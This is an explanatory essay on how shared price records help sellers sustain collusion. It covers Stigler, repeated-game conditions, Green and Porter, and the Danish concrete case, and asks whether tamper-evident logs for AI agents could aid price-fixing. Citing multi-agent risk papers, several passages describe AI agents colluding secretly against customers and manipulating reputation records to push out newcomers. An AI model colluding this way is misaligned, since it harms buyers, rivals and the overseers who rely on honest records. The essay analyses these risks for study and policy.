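# Market transparency and collusion: whether shared records help sellers and AI agents cooperate against their customers

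## What is market transparency, and why would sellers who collude want it?

Market transparency is the extent to which buyers and sellers can see the actual prices and trades in a market. Consumer agencies encourage it because they expect buyers who can compare prices to choose the cheaper seller. It is also useful to sellers who collude, because each needs to know whether the others are still keeping their prices high and can check this in a record of prices or sales.

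Business partners who share a ledger that none of them can secretly alter can check one another's conduct, so they can risk working with people they have little other reason to trust. Members of a price-fixing ring distrust each other for much the same reasons, so the same ledger would help them too. This is a problem for anyone who designs shared records, now including records for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as placing an order or setting a price. Engineers are designing these records so that agents belonging to different companies can deal with each other honestly, but the economics of price-fixing gives some reason to ask whether the agents' owners could also use them to collude.

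### Collusion among three bakeries

Suppose three bakeries supply all the cafés in a town. When they compete, a loaf costs about 2 euros, which covers the bakeries' costs and a modest profit. If all three charge 3 euros, the cafés have no other supplier and each bakery earns much more. Collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level like this, by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts over time. The bakers might meet and agree on 3 euros, which would make them a cartel, a group of sellers that colludes by explicit agreement. Or they might never speak. One raises its price, the others notice and follow, and each understands that if it cuts its price, the others will cut theirs. Economists call this tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, describes it as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits even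 without an explicit agreement.

Either way, each bakery has a reason to cheat. One could quietly offer the largest café a price of 2.80 euros, win its whole order, and go on charging everyone else 3 euros. A secret price cut like this is a deviation, and so is selling in a part of town that the cartel assigned to another member. If the other two bakeries find out, they may drop their own prices to 2 euros for some months. Economists call a period of low prices that punishes a suspected deviation a price war.

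The threat of a price war holds a bakery back only if its owner cares enough about those later months. The discount factor, written δ, expresses how much the owner cares as a number between 0 and 1. An owner with a monthly discount factor of 0.95 values 100 euros of profit next month as much as 95 euros now. High interest rates lower the discount factor, as does anything else that makes an owner want money sooner. A baker who plans to sell the business at Christmas has little reason to fear a price war in the spring.

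### What a cartel has to do

To keep the price high, the bakeries have to do four things. They have to agree on terms, which is harder than picking one price because large and small cafés cost different amounts to serve and will accept different prices. They have to find out whether any bakery is cheating, and punish it if so. They also have to keep a fourth bakery from opening, since a price of 3 euros a loaf will attract competitors.

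Shared records help colluding sellers most directly by exposing cheats. A bakery cannot punish a secret discount it never learns of, and an owner who expects to go unnoticed has little reason not to offer one. The effect of records on the other tasks of collusion is more mixed. In *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, a survey for competition lawyers, Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) distinguish information about past conduct, which sellers use to monitor an existing understanding, from talk about future intentions, which helps them reach one. They add that detailed data let sellers punish the culprit instead of everybody. But when the data are public, outsiders can also use them to spot a profitable market to enter, which a cartel wants to prevent.

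*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of empirical studies and concluded that cheating or poor monitoring breaks up cartels only occasionally. New entrants caused more trouble, as did the need to revise the agreement when business conditions changed, and price wars often grew out of bargaining over the revision. Many of the cartels survived. Monitoring may still matter, though. The review also describes sophisticated cartels that developed several ways of watching their members at once, so cheating may bring down few cartels partly because the successful ones work hard at catching it.

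### Stigler's argument about secret price cuts

The idea that a cartel's success depends on information goes back to George Stigler. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), he assumed that the sellers in an oligopoly (a market with few sellers) would like to collude, and asked why they succeed in some markets and fail in others. A member of a price agreement who can secretly give discounts will earn more than one who keeps to the agreed price, so the members have to enforce the agreement. For Stigler, enforcement consists mostly of detecting discounts, because a discount that everyone knows about stops being profitable as soon as the others match it. If detection is slow or patchy, the members must either accept a price not much above the competitive one, so that cheating gains them little, or limit the agreement to the customers they can watch.

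Members of some colluding groups have inspected one another's accounts to detect secret discounts, but Stigler thought that this gave only limited assurance and that nothing could replace learning the price from the buyer. Buyers are not always reliable sources, though. A café owner may invent a low offer from a rival bakery to see whether her own supplier will match it. She may also keep quiet about a real offer, having learned that the discount disappears once she mentions it. A seller who secretly cuts prices cannot easily hide the extra business, so the other sellers look at which customers have moved and to whom, and try to judge whether a secret discount explains it.

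This evidence is noisy. If a bakery loses four cafés to the same rival in a month, the rival may have cut its price, or the cafés may prefer its bread. The *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010), printed alongside a reissue of the article, compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who loses 20 rounds out of 50, where chance would predict 15, might put it down to luck. If she kept losing at the same rate and lost 400 rounds out of 1,000, she would conclude that the die was crooked.

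From this Stigler drew several predictions about where collusion should work.

- It should hold better against small buyers than large ones, because a discount has to reach many small buyers to be worth giving, and word gets out. If each such discount has a one in a hundred chance of reaching a rival's ears, then giving it to 100 customers carries a 63% chance of discovery, and giving it to 1,000 makes discovery nearly certain.
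- It should work especially well against governments that buy by sealed bid and then open the bids in public, with every bidder's price and specifications attached. Stigler called this "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting".
- It should work badly where the large buyers keep changing, as in construction, since nobody can tell a stolen customer from a new one.

Stigler also worked out what happens when sellers pool their information. In his example, ten sellers have 100 regular customers between them, and nine in ten of those customers would normally stay with their supplier. A seller that secretly cuts prices can raise its sales by about half before any rival using only its own information becomes suspicious. If the nine rivals combine their information, the seller can gain only about 29% undetected. These figures depend on simple assumptions, such as sellers of equal size,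 and on a somewhat arbitrary threshold for suspicion, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Stigler saw a flaw in pooling, though, since one of the firms reporting to the pool may be the one cutting prices.

His own evidence was thin. In American steel prices from 1939, the products with the largest discounts from the list price were mostly those whose prices varied most from buyer to buyer, which fits the idea that sellers discount more when they know little. He considered this and his other limited data "fairly favorable" to the theory, but not strong support for it. According to the 2010 introduction, the theory remains a central pillar of merger policy in most of the world's competition regimes. It also has modern critics. MIT News' *Study offers new view of how cartels work* describes a model by the economists Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky in which secrecy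 among members can make a cartel stronger.

### Transparency for buyers and transparency for rivals

Stigler wrote about what sellers can see of each other, while most public arguments for transparency concern what buyers can see. Using one word for both causes much confusion. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that consumer agencies and competition authorities often seem to disagree flatly, with the former wanting information to flow freely and the latter suspicious of it. They attribute this to the two having different information and different readers in mind. A shopper wants retail prices, product features and warranty terms. A seller monitoring a competitor wants individual past transactions, quantities sold, spare capacity and customer names. In the bakers' town, a price list in the shop window is transparency for buyers, and a weekly sheet of each bakery's deliveries, shared only among the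 three bakers, is transparency for rivals.

In practice, a published price reaches both buyers and sellers. When Denmark's competition authority published the price of concrete in the 1990s to help buyers, prices rose instead. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that even information that helps only buyers has two opposite effects on collusion. If every café can see every bakery's price, a discount pulls in more customers, so cheating on the cartel becomes more tempting. But well-informed cafés also make the price war that follows fiercer and less profitable for every bakery, which discourages cheating. Theory alone cannot settle which effect is stronger, because that depends on the details of the market. Overgaard and Møllgaard lean cautiously towards the view that better-informed buyers make collusion harder.

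They also caution against treating every exchange of information between rivals as suspect. An insurer that cannot see a new customer's accident record may misjudge the risk, so sharing such records can make the market work better. A firm can often compare its performance with its industry's using an average, which is much less useful to a cartel than figures for each firm.

### What a shared log is

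Computer engineers' version of a common ledger is the shared log, which *AgileLog* (2026) defines as an ordered and durable sequence of records that users can add to at the end and read at any position. A log is tamper-evident if anyone who checks it can detect a later change or deletion. One common method uses a hash, a short code computed from data that comes out differently if the data change. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for dealings between AI agents, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. The agent also signs each entry with a private cryptographic key, which ties the entry to that agent and makes it hard to disown later.

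Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a system in which clients write events, a logger that nobody needs to trust stores them, and auditors demand proof that old events are still there and unchanged. Tampering remains possible, and nobody will discover it if nobody audits the log. The system also can't ensure that entries are true, because a dishonest client can write false ones. Such a log would therefore fix only part of the weakness that Stigler found in pooled information. An audit would expose a cartel member that rewrote last month's sales figures, but not one that entered false figures in the first place, unless a buyer or a payment system also wrote to the log.

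Designs for shared records differ in who can write to them and who can read them. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Meta, gives each agent its own log and records every action there before the agent carries it out, so that a checking program can stop it. Agents working together can read each other's logs to avoid duplicating work, and the paper reports that this let a team of six agents do 17% more work with 41% fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model processes). Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering AI agents on a public blockchain, is far more open. A client, human or agent, can post a score from 0 to 100 for an agent that it has dealt with, optionally with proof of payment showing who paid whom. Anyone can read the score or add a response, and nobody can delete the hashes (short codes computed from data) stored on the blockchain.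 In the most closed of the three designs, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each organisation keeps its own signed log and stores the details of each action only as hashes, so an auditor can confirm what happened without the log exposing the contents.

Who can read the records matters most for collusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "authorised parties" to be able to reconstruct what an agent did, which could mean a regulator, a customer or a competitor, depending on who authorises them. Builders haven't settled these questions, and *Right to History* (2026) found that none of the agent frameworks it reviewed produced a lasting, tamper-evident record that an outsider could verify. Such records could also help expose a cartel. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof directory of agents with permanent identities,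 and checks on their transactions for signs of price-fixing.

### Who pays for cooperation inside a group

Cooperation becomes collusion when it harms somebody outside the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines collusion broadly, as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the word to AI agents that cooperate "in an undesired manner", which leaves open who doesn't want the cooperation. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the field's open problems. A log of the agents' actions is not enough to locate that boundary, because three bakeries that share a delivery van might keep much the same records as three that share a price list.

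Collusion usually harms consumers by raising prices. In the example, the cafés pay more, and then so do their customers. Buyers can collude as well. Dairies that agree on what to pay for milk harm the farmers who supply them, and employers who agree not to outbid each other hold down wages. In a rigged auction, whoever is paying for the work loses money, and sometimes an outside bidder does too, if the colluding bidders cut their price just long enough to drive that bidder away. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that collusion between AI systems could force out firms in poorer regions and leave markets with fewer sellers.

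Collusion can also harm other AI agents through shared records. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that collude in an open environment can shape the reputation records and lists of tools that newcomers rely on. A newcomer reading such a record cannot easily tell that a poor score came from the rivals it was about to undercut.

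## How does seeing each other's records keep sellers from cheating?

Stigler explained why colluding sellers want to catch secret price cuts. Later economists used the theory of repeated games, which studies people who deal with each other repeatedly and can react to what happened before. They calculated how quickly the sellers must catch a cut and how much it costs them to suspect the wrong seller. Together, these calculations give a rough estimate of what a shared record is worth to the sellers.

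### The basic condition

Suppose that a fourth bakery has opened in the town. The four are identical, sell the same bread and keep the price high together. Let M stand for the monopoly profit, the most that the four could earn between them in a month if they set prices as a single firm would. Profit here means whatever a bakery earns beyond the modest return of a competitive market. Each bakery gets M/4 a month, and since a bakery counts next month's profit at only δ times its face value, a bakery that keeps to the agreement for ever has a stream of profit worth

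M/4 + δM/4 + δ²M/4 + … = (M/4) / (1 − δ).

Now one bakery undercuts the others by a cent. All the cafés switch to it, and because its price has hardly changed, it earns almost the whole of M. It carries on like this for k months before the others see what it has done. They then drop their prices to the competitive level for good, and nobody earns anything extra again. The cheat's stream is worth

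M + δM + … + δ^(k−1)M = M(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ).

Cheating does not pay if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Cancelling M and (1 − δ) leaves 1/4 ≥ 1 − δ^k, and the same steps with n sellers in place of four give the general condition:

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With four sellers, the right-hand side is 0.75. If the others discover cheating after one month, the monthly discount factor must be at least 0.75 to sustain the agreement. If they need three months, it must be at least about 0.91, and if they need a year, about 0.976. The table gives the minimum discount factor for some other numbers of sellers.

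| Months before the others notice | 2 sellers | 4 sellers | 10 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.976 | 0.991 |

Suppose that M is 12,000 euros and the owners have a monthly discount factor of 0.95. Keeping the agreement is then worth 60,000 euros to each bakery, while cheating is worth about 54,300 euros if it is discovered after five months and about 63,600 if it is discovered after six. Bakeries therefore have no reason to cheat if they compare delivery records every quarter, but they all do if they compare them once a year. Cheating is more tempting when there are more sellers, because each has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to take from the others.

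*The Theory of Industrial Organization*, Jean Tirole's standard text from the late 1980s, derives the result for two sellers and a one-period lag from trigger strategies, in which each seller charges the monopoly price as long as everyone has always done so, and otherwise charges its cost forever. This requires no contract or trust. The threat is believable because once a rival is selling at cost, a seller can do no better than to sell at cost too. But the sellers must have no known last day of business. In a final month, nobody could punish a cheat, so everyone would cheat. Knowing this, they would also cheat in the month before, and the agreement would unravel back to the start.

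Overgaard and Møllgaard give a more general version in which a seller who cheats doesn't necessarily win the whole market. Their "temptation" is the extra profit from one period of cheating, and their "adherence" is the profit a seller loses per period once collusion ends. For collusion to last, the discount factor raised to the power k must be at least the temptation divided by the sum of the temptation and the adherence. If a bakery can raise its profit by only half when it cheats, because most cafés are slow to switch, that fraction is a third instead of three quarters, and the agreement survives a much longer delay.

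The lag can also be zero. Tirole describes an auction, analysed by the economist Paul Milgrom, in which two sellers compete for a contract while the price falls step by step until one of them drops out. If a seller breaks a collusive understanding by staying in, the other sees it immediately and can stay in too until the price reaches cost. The cheat gains nothing, even briefly, so the sellers can collude however impatient they are. With k = 0, the condition becomes 1 ≥ 1 − 1/n, which always holds.

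### How much a delay matters

If the condition is taken literally, sellers seem to have little reason to go to much trouble over records. A discount factor of 0.976 a month corresponds to an interest rate of about 33% a year, far more than a healthy firm pays to borrow. If the four bakeries discounted future profit at 10% a year, they could sustain their agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for about three years.

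The assumption behind k is also odd, because a bakery that loses every customer overnight knows something has happened without a shared record. The condition fits better where sales are large and rare. Tirole mentions manufacturers that sell to a few big buyers under secret contracts, and orders so large and infrequent that the next chance to retaliate is a long way off. In those markets, k measures the wait for the next big contract as much as the wait for information, and a shared record can shorten only the wait for information.

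Cheating is harder to deter among real sellers for two reasons. First, the interest rate is not their only reason to value future profit less, since a new competitor may arrive or a regulator may break up the cartel before they earn it. Second, sellers may never find out that one of them cheated. Overgaard and Møllgaard work out the case in which the others notice a one-month price cut with probability p, and a cheat who escapes notice goes back to the agreement. For four sellers, their condition becomes δ ≥ 3/(3 + p). The required δ is 0.75, as before, if detection is certain, 0.86 if the chance of detection is even, and 0.97 if it is one in ten.

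In all these calculations, the sellers never blame an innocent seller. If nobody cheats, the price war never happens, so the sellers lose nothing by threatening the harshest one possible. Stigler's sellers could blame an innocent seller, because they had to guess from their own sales whether somebody had cut prices.

### When a slump looks like cheating

Tirole's model of secret price cuts adds that guesswork to the repeated game. Two bakeries sell identical bread and cannot see each other's prices. In any month, with probability α (alpha), there is no demand at all, perhaps because the cafés close for a festival. Otherwise demand is normal, and the two share M if they charge the same price. A bakery that sells nothing in a month cannot tell whether the cafés were closed or its rival undercut it. Tirole concedes that this all-or-nothing demand is contrived, but it is the simplest way to create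 that uncertainty.

The bakeries' rule is to charge the monopoly price until one of them has a month without sales, then charge the competitive price for T months before returning to the monopoly price. This price war has to follow every month without sales, whatever the cause, because otherwise a bakery would cheat and blame the festival.

Let V be the value to a bakery of all its future profit at the start of a normal month of collusion, and W the same value at the start of a war. A war brings T months without profit and then a return to collusion, so W = δ^T × V. A bakery that keeps to the rule has

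V = (1 − α)(M/2 + δV) + αδW.

The first part is a month with sales, after which collusion goes on. The second is a slump, after which a war begins. A bakery that undercuts gets the whole market if there is any demand, and a war follows either way:

(1 − α)(M + δW) + αδW.

Undercutting does not pay if the second expression is no larger than the first, which simplifies to

δ(V − W) ≥ M/2.

The left-hand side is the cost of a war that starts next month, and the right-hand side is what a cheat gains this month. To find how long the war has to be, replace W by δ^T × V in the equation for V and solve it:

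V = (1 − α)(M/2) / (1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)).

Putting this into the condition and collecting terms gives

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

If demand never slumps (α = 0) and the price war lasts forever, the condition reduces to δ ≥ 1/2, the textbook result for two sellers.

Suppose that one month in ten is a slump and the monthly discount factor is 0.9. With a one-month war, the left-hand side is 0.972, just short of 1, and the war would cost a cheat about 0.37 M, less than the 0.5 M gained by cheating. With a two-month war, the left-hand side is 1.037 and the cost rises to about 0.66 M, so two months is the shortest war that deters cheating. The bakeries have no reason to choose a longer one, since they will certainly have to fight some wars and each extra month costs them profit. At T = 2, collusion is worth about 3.84 M to each bakery.

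On average, a slump comes once in every ten months of collusion and sets off a two-month price war, so the town has a price war in two months out of every twelve even though nobody cheats. Tirole points out that the bakeries could lose a little less by drawing lots between two lengths of war, so that the threat is only just strong enough to prevent cheating. Here that would mean a one-month war slightly more often than a two-month war, and the value would rise to 4 M, provided both bakeries could see the draw.

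### The same bakeries with a record

Now suppose the two bakeries share a record of every price that each has offered. If a month passes without sales and the record shows that both kept their prices high, they know the cafés were closed, and they carry on colluding. They start a price war only if the record shows a price cut. Since a cut would end the collusion for good, neither bakery makes one. Each bakery then earns M/2 in nine months out of ten, so the value of collusion is 0.45 M / (1 − 0.9) = 4.5 M, about 17% more than without the record.

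The gain depends heavily on how often slumps occur. The results below come from the formulas with the discount factor still at 0.9 and other values of α.

| Chance of a slump each month | Shortest war that works, without a record | Value without a record | Value with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 months | 4.38 M | 4.75 M |
| 0.10 | 2 months | 3.84 M | 4.50 M |
| 0.20 | 2 months | 2.98 M | 4.00 M |
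| 0.30 | 4 months | 1.81 M | 3.50 M |
| 0.40 | 8 months | 0.98 M | 3.00 M |
| 0.45 | none | no collusion | 2.75 M |

Shared records make collusion easier in a steady market, but when slumps are frequent the bakeries may be unable to collude without them. Without records, even a permanent price war deters cheating only if (1 − α)δ is at least 1/2, where α is the chance of a slump in any month and δ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, this fails once α exceeds about 0.44. If slumps happen in half of all months or more, it fails however patient the bakeries are. Tirole explains that frequent slumps reduce the future profit that a cheat puts at risk. A longer war can't make up for this, because it also follows slumps when nobody cheated.

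With the record, a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to deter cheating, however common slumps are. The bakeries choose their prices before they know whether the cafés will open, so a cheat expects (1 − α)M this month and nothing afterwards, while an honest bakery expects (1 − α)M/2 every month. The chance of a slump reduces both payoffs by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

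This result depends on a record of the prices themselves. If the bakeries instead learned afterwards only whether the cafés had been open, a bakery that cut its price in a slump would go undetected. The requirement would then be slightly stricter, δ ≥ 1/(2 − α), which is 0.625 when slumps occur in four months out of ten.

### Green and Porter's price wars

Tirole's model simplifies one in Green and Porter (1984), *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Their sellers choose how much to produce, and the market sets a single price that depends on total output and on random changes in demand that nobody observes directly. The sellers hold back output to keep the price high, and they agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they enter a price war, in which for a fixed time they all produce as much as they would if they were not colluding. In equilibrium,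 the profit a seller would gain by producing slightly more equals the expected loss from making a price war more likely.

In this model, as in Tirole's, no cartel member ever cheats. Each can work out that restraint is the best policy for all the others, so when the price collapses, they all know that demand was weak. They still fight a price war, because if they were known to forgive low prices whenever they believed no one had cheated, restraint would no longer be the best policy and that belief would be false.

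In Green and Porter's model, a working cartel produces sharp falls in price followed by recoveries. Economists had tended to see this pattern as evidence that a cartel had broken down and re-formed, and some concluded that such markets hardly needed the attention of competition authorities. Green and Porter's example was American rail freight in the 1880s, which they thought fitted their assumptions well. They illustrated the pattern with an imaginary industry in which a trade association sends its members the market price every week. In any week of collusion, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger and starting a price war. Wars break out about once a year and last ten weeks. According to Green and Porter, these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the railways.

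They called this "presumptive evidence" and admitted that few industries would meet their assumptions. Another reason for caution is that the model has no bargaining, whereas Levenstein and Suslow found that price wars often grew out of bargaining over a cartel's terms. However, *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, reports similar wars among simple learning programs. The model's rule for price wars is also not the best a cartel could devise. Tirole describes later work by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti, who searched for the most profitable rule of any kind. Their rule also switches between collusion and war when the price crosses a threshold, but the war has no fixed length, and during it the sellers may produce more than each would choose for itself.

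Green and Porter's assumptions show where a record would change things. They required a stable industry, so that sellers could learn what to expect. Sellers also had to choose only their quantity, because if they could divide the market by region or product, they could single out a suspect. In the model they can only punish everybody. All information except each seller's own output had to be public, so that everyone would agree on when a price war had begun. The information also had to be imperfect, which Green and Porter noted rules out industries with a few publicly announced deals, such as contracts awarded by sealed bid, and industries in which firms have accurate, up-to-date figures for market shares.

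In those industries, firms can collude without price wars. Green and Porter give the example of firms that take turns winning contracts. The others would notice at once if a firm bid low out of turn, so no firm does, and an observer sees only monopoly pricing. Green and Porter saw this as a problem for economists trying to detect collusion from market data, because a threat that always works is never carried out and so doesn't appear in the data. A good shared record would therefore make collusion more profitable and remove the price wars that might have revealed the cartel.

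### Kandori's result

The bakeries gained from their record in every row of the table. The economist Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, better information can never hurt a group like theirs. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) restates his result and extends it to markets where costs and demand change over time. In their version, sellers with more precise information can still sustain every outcome they could before, so the highest profit the industry can sustain never falls.

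Here, one source of information is at least as precise as another if someone with the first could produce the second by adding random noise. For example, a list of exact prices is more precise than a list with some entries changed at random, because anyone with the exact list could make such changes.

The proof is that sellers with better information can always agree to act as if they had the worse information, and so repeat whatever they did before. The two bakeries could ignore their record of prices, start a price war after every month without sales, and still earn their 3.84 M. The record also gives them a more profitable option, which they take. Other markets may offer no better option, so the result is only that the highest profit sellers could earn cannot fall. An actual group may earn much less than that.

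The result has conditions, and the most important are about who sees what.

- The signals must be public, meaning that every seller sees the same information about past conduct and knows that the others see it too.
- Sellers must base their decisions only on those public signals. They may not also act on something that one of them alone has noticed.
- They need a random event that all can observe, like the drawing of lots for the length of a war, so that they can add the same noise to the signal.

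Sugaya and Wolitzky add that in changing markets, all sellers must also observe current costs and demand perfectly. The argument fails when sellers hold private information, since nobody can make a seller ignore what only it knows. A shared log that every member reads comes close to meeting the first condition, but whether the second is met depends on what else the members know.

### Settling on a price

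The argument so far assumes that the sellers know which price they are defending, but the theory does not determine that price. M cancelled out of the first condition, so the same discount factor that sustains the monopoly price of 3 euros also sustains 2.80, 2.20 or any other price above the competitive one. Tirole calls the many possible outcomes "an embarrassment of riches" and notes that sellers must somehow settle on one. Economists often assume that identical sellers will choose the monopoly price and share the profit equally. Sellers with different costs have no such obvious choice, because the one with the lower costs would prefer a lower price.

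A shared record of prices also helps sellers raise prices together, because it shows them all what each one charges now, which gives them a common starting point. One seller can raise its price, knowing the others will see it, and quickly lower it again if nobody follows. If prices are secret, that seller may lose customers for weeks before the others learn that it was trying to lead an increase.

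Records can also simplify what sellers have to agree on. Tirole recounts how General Electric used a book of published prices for its equipment and multiplied them all by a single number. Its rival used the same book prices and ended up with the same multiplier, so the two companies had only one figure to match even though their products were complicated. General Electric also announced that it would charge all buyers alike. It put a six-month price-protection clause in its contracts, and it hired a public accounting firm to enforce the promise, which made secret discounts hard to give.

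If Overgaard and Møllgaard are right about the different uses of past figures and stated intentions, a list of prices taking effect next month helps sellers find a common price more than a ledger of last month's deliveries does, even if the ledger is much more accurate.

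## What happened when Denmark published concrete prices?

In 1994, the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers had charged. The figures usually came out about three months after the sales. The authority hoped building contractors would use them to find cheaper suppliers. Instead, the average published price rose 19% between January and October. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, argue that the figures helped the sellers compete less fiercely.

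### A law that relied on transparency

Denmark's Competition Act of 1990 did not ban agreements between competitors outright. The Competition Council, which applied the Act, could act against an agreement only after assessing the harm it did. The Act's stated purpose was to promote competition, partly through "the largest possible transparency of competitive conditions".

The reasoning appears in the bill behind the Act, the Danish parliament's *Forslag til Konkurrencelov* ("Bill for a Competition Act", Folketinget 1989). The drafters considered transparency the most important way to achieve the Act's aims, and expected that the Council would need to intervene less in more transparent markets. They wanted producers, dealers and consumers to learn about prices and terms as easily and cheaply as possible, and they listed competitors first among the likely readers of the published information.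 The Council could withhold figures if publishing them would defeat the Act's purpose. But according to Albaek and colleagues, the 1986 government report that prepared the law had a long chapter on the advantages of transparency and mentioned no harmful effects.

### The concrete market

Ready-mixed concrete keeps for only about two hours without additives, so a factory can normally supply building sites only within about twenty miles. Denmark had 115 production sites, but typically fewer than five could serve any one customer. Two companies, Unicon and 4K, had sites across the country. Unicon, which belonged to Denmark's only cement producer, had 43% of the national market by 1989, and 4K had 11% in 1987. Local firms owned the remaining sites, and new competitors seldom appeared.

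The market had few sellers, little entry and a product that is the same whoever makes it, so collusion should have been fairly easy. But sellers could not see what their rivals really charged, because they posted list prices that rarely changed and then gave each customer a confidential discount. Over the study period, the average discount was between 25% and 31% of the list price, depending on the grade of concrete, and the largest discounts around Aarhus reached 38%. Unicon and 4K had almost identical list prices, usually the highest in their region, but also gave the largest discounts, so a competitor could learn very little about their actual prices from their price lists.

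Some observers and officials thought this secrecy weakened competition, and in October 1993 the Council decided to end it. It collected invoice prices from 18 production sites, with seven in and around Copenhagen, six in the Aarhus region and five in Northern Jutland. It chose two standard grades of concrete, a weaker one for house foundations and a stronger one for uses such as staircases. For each site, the Council's newsletter gave the list price, the average price customers had paid, and the average of the five lowest prices, all for the first month of a quarter.

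Each seller could see from the average of the five lowest prices how low its rivals had priced to win an order, which Stigler's sellers had to guess from customers switching suppliers. The record was still incomplete, and a discount given only in February, for instance, would not have appeared in it.

### How prices changed

While the published concrete prices rose by 19%, consumer prices rose by 1.9%, wholesale prices by 1.6% and the prices of imported raw materials by 1.1%. An index of the cost of building homes barely changed. Concrete prices roughly levelled off after October 1994 and were still at about the new level in 1995.

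The 19% rise in the national average mostly reflects the Aarhus region, whose six sites made up about 70% of the weight. Prices rose much less in the other two regions. If the Aarhus sites had raised their prices by 25%, a 5% rise at the other twelve sites would have produced the national figure.

Albaek and colleagues therefore examined four sites that supplied the city of Aarhus. Unicon and 4K each had one in the city, about two kilometres apart. The other two, 25 and 40 kilometres away, belonged to a single owner, so the four sites had only three owners. The Council's sample left out one other local competitor, but the four sites together had nearly the whole market. Overgaard and Møllgaard's 2005 account describes the four as the only sellers. The table shows the prices of the weaker grade at these sites alongside the dates when the Council released its figures.

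| Month of the sales | Release of the figures | Prices around Aarhus |
|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | 8 April 1994 | Wide differences between sites |
| April 1994 | 5 July 1994 | Lowest prices roughly unchanged since January, averages slightly higher |
| July 1994 | Usually about three months after the sales | 20–25% higher than in April |
| October 1994 and later | Usually about three months after the sales | Roughly level |

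Prices barely moved before the sellers had figures to react to. In April, they had only just received the January prices, and some April invoices came from contracts they had signed earlier. By July, they had known the January prices for almost three months, and on 5 July they received the April prices too. Albaek and colleagues interpret the jump as a single adjustment to the new information. The timing is consistent with this, but the Council's samples were three months apart, so they can't show in which week or month prices rose.

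The sites also came to charge nearly the same. Early on, their prices differed by up to 30% from the average of the four, but by the end of the period they differed by only 2–4%. This happened with both grades of concrete, and with both average and lowest prices. The lowest prices also rose towards the averages, so the sellers had stopped giving their largest discounts. Prices in Aarhus converged as the cheap sellers raised theirs. Better-informed contractors could also have made prices converge, since few would knowingly pay more for the same concrete, but one would expect them to do so by forcing the expensive sellers down.

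The sellers did not need fast or complete information for this. Under the condition in the previous section, four reasonably patient sellers could sustain an agreement despite a three-month delay. Overgaard and Møllgaard add that transparency can hurt buyers when sellers can react to the new information first. A few concrete makers had an obvious interest in studying the Council's newsletter, while a contractor had less reason to study it because concrete was only one of many things to buy.

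### Other explanations for the rise

Prices can also rise because demand grows, sellers run out of capacity or their costs go up. Albaek and colleagues checked each possibility.

Demand did grow after a deep recession in Danish construction ended in the summer of 1993, and the country produced almost 20% more ready-mixed concrete in 1994 than the year before. But output was still lower than in 1991, and the industry had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, when output was over 50% higher than in 1994, the factories used about 41% of their capacity and the delivery lorries about 62%. If capacity was the same in 1994, as Albaek and colleagues understood it to be, the factories used at most about 27% of it and the lorries about 41%. A region that ran short could also have brought in lorries from elsewhere. Sellers with so much idle equipment would normally compete for the extra orders instead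 of raising their prices by a fifth.

Costs explain even less. Wages and energy prices hardly changed between 1993 and 1994, and the price of cement, the most important raw material, fell. The cement producer charged all concrete makers the same delivered price.

A building boom in Aarhus alone might not have shown up in the national statistics. *Supplementary Materials for "Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?"* (1997) therefore compares the county of Aarhus with the whole country. Between the first and second quarters of 1994, just before concrete prices jumped, the floor area of newly started buildings grew by about 75% in Denmark but only about 23% in the county. The county's share of the country's unemployed construction workers fell slightly, from 12.5% to 12.2%, then rose to 13.0% in the next quarter. Neither measure suggests that Aarhus was doing better than other places.

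Comparing the three regions provides another check. If the published figures helped sellers watch each other, prices should have risen most in Aarhus, where a few neighbouring sellers could see nearly all of their competition in the newsletter. Around Copenhagen, the Council sampled only half of the sites, so sellers there would still have had to guess many of their rivals' prices. In thinly populated Northern Jutland, none of the sampled sites were close neighbours. Some may have been the only supplier in their area, and a seller without competitors gains little from knowing other sellers' prices.

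The regional pattern fits the explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if somebody had predicted it beforehand. The largest discounts before the jump were also in the Aarhus region, so prices there had further to rise, whatever the cause.

### What the study could not check

Albaek and colleagues could not compare their prices with those in regions where the Council published nothing, because no such figures were publicly available. They also had no prices from before January 1994. The Council held some but refused to release them because it had not collected them for publication. The three economists also lacked figures for each firm's costs and capacity, so they could not calculate how profitable different pricing strategies would have been.

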